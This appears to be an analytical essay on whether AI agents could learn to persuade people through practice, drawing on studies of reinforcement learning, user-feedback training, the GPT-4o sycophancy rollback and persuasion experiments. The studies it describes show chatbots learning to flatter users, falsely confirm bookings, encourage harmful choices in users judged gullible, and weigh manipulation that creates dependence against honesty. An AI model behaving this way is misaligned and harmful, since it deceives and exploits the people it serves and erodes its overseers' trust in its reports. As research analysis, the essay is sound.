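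Test scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Practice on code also improved mathematics scores, by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points for two models with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that their system, which needs no prepared lessons, scored 1.8 points higher overall than earlier models trained on practice problems that people had picked.

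The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the larger ones gained more from the same practice. The method also needs software that can check the answers. An agent learning to persuade people could invent a million arguments in the same way, but no program can test whether an argument convinces someone. One of the models also produced worrying reasoning, which the researchers call the "uh-oh moment", so an agent that chooses its own lessons may learn something that nobody wanted it to.

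A model can also change its own weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of things the passage implies. The researchers train a copy of the model on that material, then test it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If the copy does better, the model receives a reward for writing that kind of material. Accuracy with this method was 47.0 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent for a model trained on the passages alone.

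This is close to the popular idea of a machine that learns as it goes, but it has two problems. Each piece of study material takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the system has to train and test a model to find out whether the material helped. A million evaluations run one after another would take about a year to a year and a half. The model's accuracy on earlier passages also fell gradually as it added more, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

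*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures the damage each update would do, then accepts, shrinks or rejects the update. This reduces forgetting, but presumably also keeps the model from learning some lessons. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues had a model learn from a version of itself that could see a worked example. They report that one model could learn several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones, so forgetting may be a temporary obstacle. But their method still needs someone to supply the examples, and learning a few skills in a row is a much shorter test than years of unsupervised experience.

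### Learning from live users

The fourth method is to train a model on customers' responses to it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25 per cent.

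Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Although the service was handling more than 400 million requests a day, the company needed one and a half to two hours to release each version and collect data for the next. That allows 12 to 16 rounds a day, whereas AlphaGo Zero made nearly three updates a second. One of Cursor's rounds can draw on tens of millions of requests, so the two aren't equivalent, but the comparison shows how waiting for people slows the cycle of updates.

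This method is the closest of the four to the small persuader, and it already works commercially, but it needs millions of customers and a staff of engineers. Its reward measures whether people accept the code rather than whether the code is good, and rewards based on people's approval can teach a system strange behavior.

### Learning in unfamiliar environments

A persuader that moved from writing messages to renting computers would have to learn an unfamiliar activity while doing it. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures a similar ability. It puts an agent in a small game without instructions, and the agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and to score 100 per cent an agent has to solve them about as efficiently as people do.

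The best model at the test's release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The claim that language models couldn't learn in new surroundings looked badly out of date within about six months.

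The foundation also reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same day. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. It scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage the record of earlier steps that the model works from. Comparing 0.50 with 99.9 per cent mixes an improvement in models with a change in how the test was run, so it is not a sound measure of how far AI advanced. The higher score still matters for the small persuader, because its programmer could use any harness that worked.

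These results are limited evidence about self-learning, for two reasons. The rise from March to September came from companies building new models, not from one agent practising. Each game also has fixed rules and a definite way to win, so an agent that experiments will soon get clear feedback, whereas people are less consistent.

### A million practice conversations

Suppose an agent needs a million practice conversations to become very persuasive. The number is invented, though AlphaGo Zero needed nearly five million games. How long this takes depends almost entirely on who the agent practices with.

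| Source of practice | Time for a million conversations |
|---|---|
| A simulator running 10,000 one-minute conversations at once | 100 minutes |
| A lone program with ten human conversations a day | About 274 years |
| The small persuader with 40,000 readers, one conversation each a week | 25 weeks |
| A service with 1.2 billion weekly users, one conversation each | About 8.4 minutes |

The large service gets about 119,000 conversations a minute, so it learns from people faster than this simulator learns from its own inventions. The lone program would have needed more than 200 years to learn as much.

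An agent can learn some things from far fewer than a million conversations. Suppose it is testing which of two opening lines gets more replies. Under a statistical rule of thumb, it needs to try each line about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² times, where p is the average reply rate and d is the difference between the two rates. If one line gets replies 5 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, it needs about 78 attempts each, which would take the lone program 16 days. If the rates are 5 and 6 per cent, it needs about 8,300 attempts each, which would take the lone program four and a half years, though the large service could collect them in about eight seconds.

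So a lone agent can find big improvements fairly quickly, but it can't find many small ones. This limit would matter less if a few big tricks accounted for most of persuasion, and they may. But a good language model has probably already read about the obvious tricks, so it likely has mostly small improvements left to learn from experience, and those take longer to find.

If the reward is a donation three months later, even a large service has to wait three months to see whether an approach worked. It can test thousands of approaches in parallel, but any approach that builds on earlier results has to wait for those results. A reward that arrives immediately, such as a click, allows much faster learning, which gives developers a reason to use it even if they care about something else.

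Systems already in wide use therefore have an advantage over a simple agent working alone, because they can collect more data from people. If a system learns persuasion very quickly from real conversations, it will probably belong to a company with a very large number of users. That makes the scenario of an obscure program on somebody's server less plausible, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the company's system would already have an audience when it became persuasive.

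### Practising on simulated people

The agent could instead practise on simulated people, with one language model playing the customer while another tries to persuade it. A simulator like the one in the table would finish a million of these conversations in a few hours. The program could also score each attempt by asking the simulated customer what it believes before and after, then reset the customer and try again.

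The simulator is no longer exact, though. In Go, a winning move in the simulator also wins in the real game, because the rules are the same. A message that works on a language model might fail on people, perhaps because models are more agreeable or process long arguments more thoroughly.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, many of which tested messages, and compared its predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high enough to be useful, because a message that looked three standard deviations better than average in simulation would really be about 2.55 better, if the usual bell-curve assumptions held.

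However, those experiments mostly involved a single message and an immediate answer, not a friendship that lasts for months. Training would also push the agent towards unusual messages that score extremely well in simulation, and the simulator is most likely to be wrong about those. A Go program's simulator stays reliable over 29 million games, but an agent that practised that long on simulated customers might mostly learn their quirks.

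A sensible agent would practise on both simulated and real people. It could try a million openings in simulation, then test the best ten on real people. If the differences were as large as 5 against 20 per cent, it would need about 780 real conversations, which would take eleven weeks at ten a day. Nobody knows whether simulated practice can produce differences that large in real people. This matters much more to a lone agent than to a company that can ask its users.

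## What systems learn when people's reactions are the reward

A system that practices on people learns to get good reactions from them. It can do that by giving them what they want, or by changing them so that they react better to whatever it gives them. A reward that counts only clicks, purchases or ratings is the same either way.

The small persuader could end up changing people without planning to. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 whenever a reader comes back the next day. Useful messages bring readers back 30 per cent of the time, while messages that hint at a disaster and promise to explain it tomorrow do so 40 per cent of the time. The program's running scores for the two kinds of message settle near 0.3 and 0.4, so it mostly sends the alarming ones.

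Manipulation can also reduce reward at first and increase it later. Suppose honest answers earn the program an average of 0.5 in every conversation with a certain reader. It could instead use one conversation to make her doubt her own judgement, which earns only 0.3 that day but 0.6 in every later conversation, because she now relies on the program. If γ is 0.9, honesty is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, and undermining her is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.7. Honesty is worth more only if γ is below two thirds. Giving more weight to future reward therefore favours this kind of manipulation, even though it might seem like a way to prevent it.

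### Steering people in simple games

The experiment closest to the claim used no language. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people's choices in three computer games. Training the programs on real players would have taken far too many rounds, so the researchers used two neural networks.

One network predicted what a person would do next. It was tiny, with at most ten units of memory that it updated after every round, and it learned from people who had played the games without interference. The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train the other network, the adversary, which received a reward when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, they tested the adversary on people recruited online.

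In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay in each round, and it tried to make people prefer a particular square. Each square had to pay exactly 25 times, so the adversary couldn't make the target square pay more often. Instead, it let the target square pay early on. Once a player had settled there, it used up the other square's payments in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players mostly saw the target square's payments.

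Another game tested self-control over 350 rounds. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the symbols and had no information about how each player was doing. It put more rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes.

In the last game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to send back. If a player invested 10 units, for example, the program received 30, and returning 10 left both sides with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the program to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the two sides' earnings. The first version began by repaying generously, cut its repayments sharply once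 people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round.

| Game | People who supplied training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for equal choice |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per player, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, for profit | 232 | 209 | The program earned more than random repayments would have brought it |
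| Trust, for fairness | 232 | 155 | The two sides' earnings were closer than with random repayments |

This is decent evidence that a simple design can learn to influence people from only a reward and a model of how they behave. The model of people also mattered. An adversary trained instead against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps running scores much like the small persuader's, got the network that imitated people to choose the target square only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the adversary trained on that network.

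But the games were narrow. Players had no reason of their own to prefer either square, so the program had hardly any resistance to overcome. It also controlled nearly everything they saw, and they couldn't look anything up or ask a friend. In a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Amir Dezfouli called the research "theoretical", though he thought its implications were "potentially quite staggering". An article in Asia Times called the situations "limited and unrealistic", which seems fair.

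The adversaries had finished training before they were tested on people, though the press release also describes the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses, which could suggest that it improved by practising on them. In two of the games, the adversaries chose each move based on the player's earlier choices, but their method stayed the same. The experiment is therefore a better test of practice on simulated people than of learning through interaction with real ones. The results are fairly encouraging for a simple agent trained on simulations. In the game with two squares, the adversary beat an even split by 26 points against the simulated players and by 20 against real ones.

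Liesl Yearsley, who ran the chatbot company Cognea from 2007 to 2014, has claimed far more. Tens of thousands of developers built chatbots with Cognea's software. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she writes that the company got every change in behaviour it wanted. She says it could double sales, or get people who had been chatting for a few seconds to spend an hour or more a day, and that users volunteered secrets, even passwords. If this is right, fairly crude chatbots were already influential more than a decade ago. But Yearsley gives no data or control groups, and someone who sold such software would naturally remember the successes.

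### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Modern chatbots can say anything, so they have many more ways to please people than an adversary with two squares. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users' ratings become the reward. The researchers started with a small language model from Meta that already avoided harmful advice almost all the time. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated the conversations up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

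The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating. Some users wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and liked encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. They reacted badly when told this but couldn't see the failure themselves, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree more and more strongly with whatever view their question implied. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would be in a better mood afterwards if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

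These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned them. Not all of them count as influence. Agreeing with a user's politics doesn't change her beliefs, except perhaps to make them a little firmer. A false booking confirmation changes what she believes, but only until she finds out at the airport that she has no booking. The advice about smoking is the clearest case of influence, because it changed what the simulated users did. It's also the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on users reliably enjoying the harmful choice and crediting the chatbot.

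The researchers then made most users reward good advice, since not everybody who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement. Each user came with a short description. It implied that "gameable" users, who could be won over by harmful answers, were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did this when the descriptions were less direct about who was gullible.

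To see why such a small group is enough, suppose 2 users in 100 give a reward of 1 only for encouragement, and the other 98 give it only for good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, and one that can tell the users apart averages 1.00. The gain is tiny, but if the chatbot makes no mistakes, nothing offsets it, so training keeps pushing the chatbot to treat the two groups differently. A chatbot that recognised only 80 per cent of the gameable users would still average more than 0.98 if it misjudged fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the others.

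Targeting therefore depends on what the system knows about the person. Companies often pay people to rate a model's answers, but the model usually has no information about who the rater will be, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) draws a similar contrast, arguing that if users' types are hidden, training should in theory optimise for an average over all of them. The small persuader writes to the same readers for months, so it would have plenty of clues about them.

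Williams and colleagues found this hard to prevent. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had another model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped. It stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the conversations about drugs and politics, borderline examples that slipped past the filter were enough to teach it plainly harmful answers.

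When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes wrote that deceiving the user would help him. The reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it arrives at its answer, so this isn't proof of a scheme. Training would make rewarded behaviour more common with or without such a justification.

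The study's main weakness is that every user was simulated. The researchers argue that running it on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that the problem would arise even if only a few real users behaved like the gameable simulated ones. That seems plausible for encouragement and flattery. Slower manipulation, in which a system gives up reward now to make someone more dependent later, remains largely untested. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps did.

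### Competing for an audience

Besides ratings, a system can be rewarded for reactions such as purchases and votes, which sellers and candidates compete for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to win over simulated audiences. A model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers with different biographies commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They used the same methods for political candidates' campaign statements and social media posts about the news.

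Training usually helped the models win, but it also made some of their messages less honest, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. After training with the customers' comments, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent of contests against the original model's, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. One pitch for a watch case, for example, advertised silicone that the product description didn't mention. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of their contests, while the share containing false information rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The abstract's figure of a 188.6 per cent increase is correct, but it amounts to about three more false posts per hundred.

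It's less clear that the models won contests because they were dishonest. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but false information in them fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.5 per cent of contests, but misrepresentation in them rose. With another simulated audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, false claims in campaign statements didn't increase on average, though populist language rose with both audiences. Training for approval seems to make a model more or less honest, depending on the audience and the task.

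El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the simulated result. This suggests that practice on simulated customers can help an agent persuade real ones. But the participants only compared texts, so they couldn't discover false claims, such as the claim that the case was silicone. Real customers send things back and leave bad reviews, and the researchers suggest that such feedback might make a model more honest.

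### Real users

Nobody appears to have published a version of these experiments in which a model learned to manipulate real people from their reactions. The closest work from 2026 is *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how a team improved a chatbot already in public use. The team built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on talking. The predictions agreed well with the team's other measure of quality, but they worked badly as a reward. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides were saying thank you and good night, so the predictor scored flattery highly. People also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so it scored long answers above such questions. The team eventually used the predictions only as an extra score for choosing among several possible answers.

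The premise about influence could fail simply because a system that can get its reward by saying good night nicely doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

However, current models can change people's minds when told to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), real participants talked to chatbots, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden, harmful aim. These instructions doubled the odds that a participant's beliefs would shift in the harmful direction. Training on people's reactions would only have to make a model use this skill more often.

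### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something like this happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

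OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The company hasn't published the weights it gave each signal, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer comes out ahead, 0.70 to 0.65, even though users rate both answers the same as before.

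Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

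OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it could backfire with people who stay satisfied because they have become dependent on the model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

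The ratings probably weren't the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about whether models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on feedback. One group found that they were, but a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed. People flatter one another in the text that models learn from, so the ratings may have amplified a tendency the model already had.

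*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who felt manipulated stopped having conversations with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. Others became very attached to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend. Within days the company brought it back for paying customers. The one change to the reward in the April update can't explain their attachment, because that update had lasted less than a week and wasn't the version they missed.

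### Whose influence it was

We can describe all this without an influential agent. People at OpenAI chose the reward, saw the test results and released the update despite their testers' doubts. GPT-4o didn't choose how to train itself, and talking to users didn't change its weights. Many of the users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* thought the company had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep people coming back, while others thought the flattery was a side effect of training. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, though any company would prefer it.

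On the other reading, the model and the company form a single learning system. OpenAI trains several candidates, and users' reactions help decide which one it releases. The released model then has millions of conversations, which produce more reactions to train on. In April, the update's effect on a small group of users persuaded the people in charge to release it to everyone. In August, OpenAI reinstated GPT-4o, which it had removed, because of the model's effect on its users. Influence includes getting people to give access, and on this reading GPT-4o gained some access, whether or not anything inside it was aiming for that.

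This reading is too broad. In 1985 Coca-Cola changed its recipe, customers protested, and the original came back after 79 days, but nobody thinks the drink was an agent. A chatbot is importantly different from a drink because it can say something different to each customer, and training can select whatever makes them loyal. Even so, the first reading fits the April episode better. The model gained no money or access that it could use for itself, and OpenAI did not report any attempt by the model to avoid the rollback. Evidence for the second reading would be a model that learned to ask its users to protest because protests kept it running.

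Employees also produced each new version of GPT-4o, so they could overrule users' ratings once they saw the problem. The small persuader in the hypothetical example updates itself after every reply, and its programmer isn't reading the messages.

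## How far AI can change what people believe and do

A small persuasive AI would matter little if talking to an AI hardly changed what people believe or do. Measuring this effect takes some care, because people's opinions change even when nobody is trying to influence them.

In the usual experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should keep the monarchy". A computer then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group that gets no such argument. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the chatbot group and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 11 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a political chatbot may already be easier to persuade. Researchers ask the question again weeks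 or months later to measure how much of the effect remains.

An effect of 11 points on this scale may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it doesn't show that 11 per cent of people changed sides. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports both the shift in points and the share of people who switched for some election experiments. Chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, and about one in ten participants there switched the party or candidate they intended to vote for. In the United States, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and about one participant in 25 switched. David Rand, a senior author of the research, pointed out that these results measure voting intentions rather than actual votes.

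Small effects are hard to detect. If individual ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average, the difference between two groups of n people has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × 25 × √(2/n), which is 6.9 points for groups of 100 and 2.2 for groups of 1,000. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions narrows the margin, but a study comparing several kinds of chatbot still needs thousands of participants.

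### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

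| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

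The first row is evidence against a sudden gain from size alone. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing, doubling a 10-point effect would take 6.3 tenfold increases, or about two million times as much computing. Among commercial models, the larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive.

But persuasiveness can jump for reasons other than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. The two differed only in the training that came after text prediction, so tracking model size alone would have missed the gain. Based on the trend for model size, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much computing.

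The second row is relevant to whether a simple design is enough. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and used the predictor to choose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken roughly fifty times as much computing to train.

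This result would help anyone trying to build a persuader at low cost, but the small model relied on a large one, because the predictor was a copy of GPT-4o. The method also needed all those conversations with people who had rated their opinions before and after. A lone program holding ten conversations a day would take more than 15 years to collect as many. The small persuader could hold that many in about ten days if each of its 40,000 readers had one conversation a week, but its readers don't fill in surveys. A simpler method, copying 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, made no clear difference.

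Personalisation made surprisingly little difference, never adding more than one point, whether the model was given only a person's initial opinion and reasons or also details such as age and party. These experiments offer little support for the common idea that a manipulative AI would work by targeting each person's particular hopes and fears, at least in a single conversation about politics with a stranger. A system that had interacted with someone for a year might do better.

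The model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to people's moral values, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The models made more false claims when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims, since a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

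In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The second figure is larger partly because someone who starts at 20 has much more room to move up than someone who starts at 80. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o.

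### Contests with debaters and canvassers

An AI that was only as persuasive as a person could still be influential, because it could talk to thousands of people at once. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models persuade better than people. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

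The AI systems' strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group, while the debaters changed them by 8.3, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

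Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have said in their place. After eight hours, their effect was 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The rules also barred the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, so campaigners with ready-made paragraphs might close some of the gap.

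AI beats debate champions mainly by giving more reasons in the same conversation. These results are impressive, but they don't suggest that AI has discovered a new way to control people. There is also little sign of explosive growth. The 13-point effect is only a little above the 10.6 points that models told to use facts achieved about a year earlier, though the comparison is rough because the issues and models differed.

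A final experiment tested canvassers on raising money, which they may care about more than winning arguments. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving.

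The abstract's "nearly 3x" comes from dividing 17.2 by 6.4, which gives 2.7, but this ratio is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. Assuming the AI still did 10.8 pence better, it would be less than twice as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 12.8 pence, and nearly twelve times as effective if it were 1 penny. The 10.8 pence difference is more reliable, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. So the AI very probably did raise more money than the canvassers, though the people asked could lose at most a pound.

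In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the debates and four and a half months after the donation experiment. The effects on opinion had faded substantially for both human and AI persuaders. When the people from the donation experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their donations. Nobody knows yet whether regular conversations would make the effects last.

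### From opinions to actions

Changing somebody's opinion is apparently not a good way to get them to act, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the researchers behind those contests. Chatbots tried to get 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, or about 13 and 20 more people in every hundred.

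There was no clear correlation between how much a chatbot changed people's opinions and how much it increased signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Of the eight approaches, arguing from facts changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the approaches increased signatures most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

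The last finding matters for the small persuader, which doesn't need to convert an opponent to get a login. The employee in the invented example already likes the program and only has to act on that. Mobilising friends may be easier than changing minds, although giving away a password is much riskier than giving a signature, because it could get somebody fired.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation that undermines people's ability to reason. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and had the model try to influence their views on public policy, an imaginary investment or an imaginary food supplement. In one version, they told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden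 aim but told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was explicitly told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Both versions outperformed the cards on most measures, but the version that manipulated more did no better than the other. In the investment task, both versions made people more willing to stake a bonus. In the supplement task, neither clearly affected what people did, and the version without explicit instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A persuader that worked well on one group or subject might therefore have to relearn a good deal for another.

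### Outside the survey

Nearly all these participants were paid to have a conversation, unlike most people who receive a message from a stranger. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the political firm Vector says that its AI agents sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 American midterm campaign and had over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. If each text went to a different person and every conversation had a 10-point effect, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.12 points, or 0.05 after a month if 40 per cent of it lasted. An AI as persuasive as a champion debater would then have about as much effect as advertising.

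Zhongren Chen, a researcher at Yale, and colleagues compared chatbots with traditional campaign methods. They concluded that political chatbots are substantially limited for now because it is hard to get large numbers of people to engage with them (PsyPost, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*).

That limit is weaker when people start the conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. A Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users found that 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). After users described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The Yale researchers didn't measure whether the recommendations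 were biased or changed any votes. Only 8 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. If two equally persuasive chatbots argued opposite sides to the same person, much of their influence might cancel out. A British experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to have that effect, so a law that required only such a label might do little to reduce chatbots' influence.

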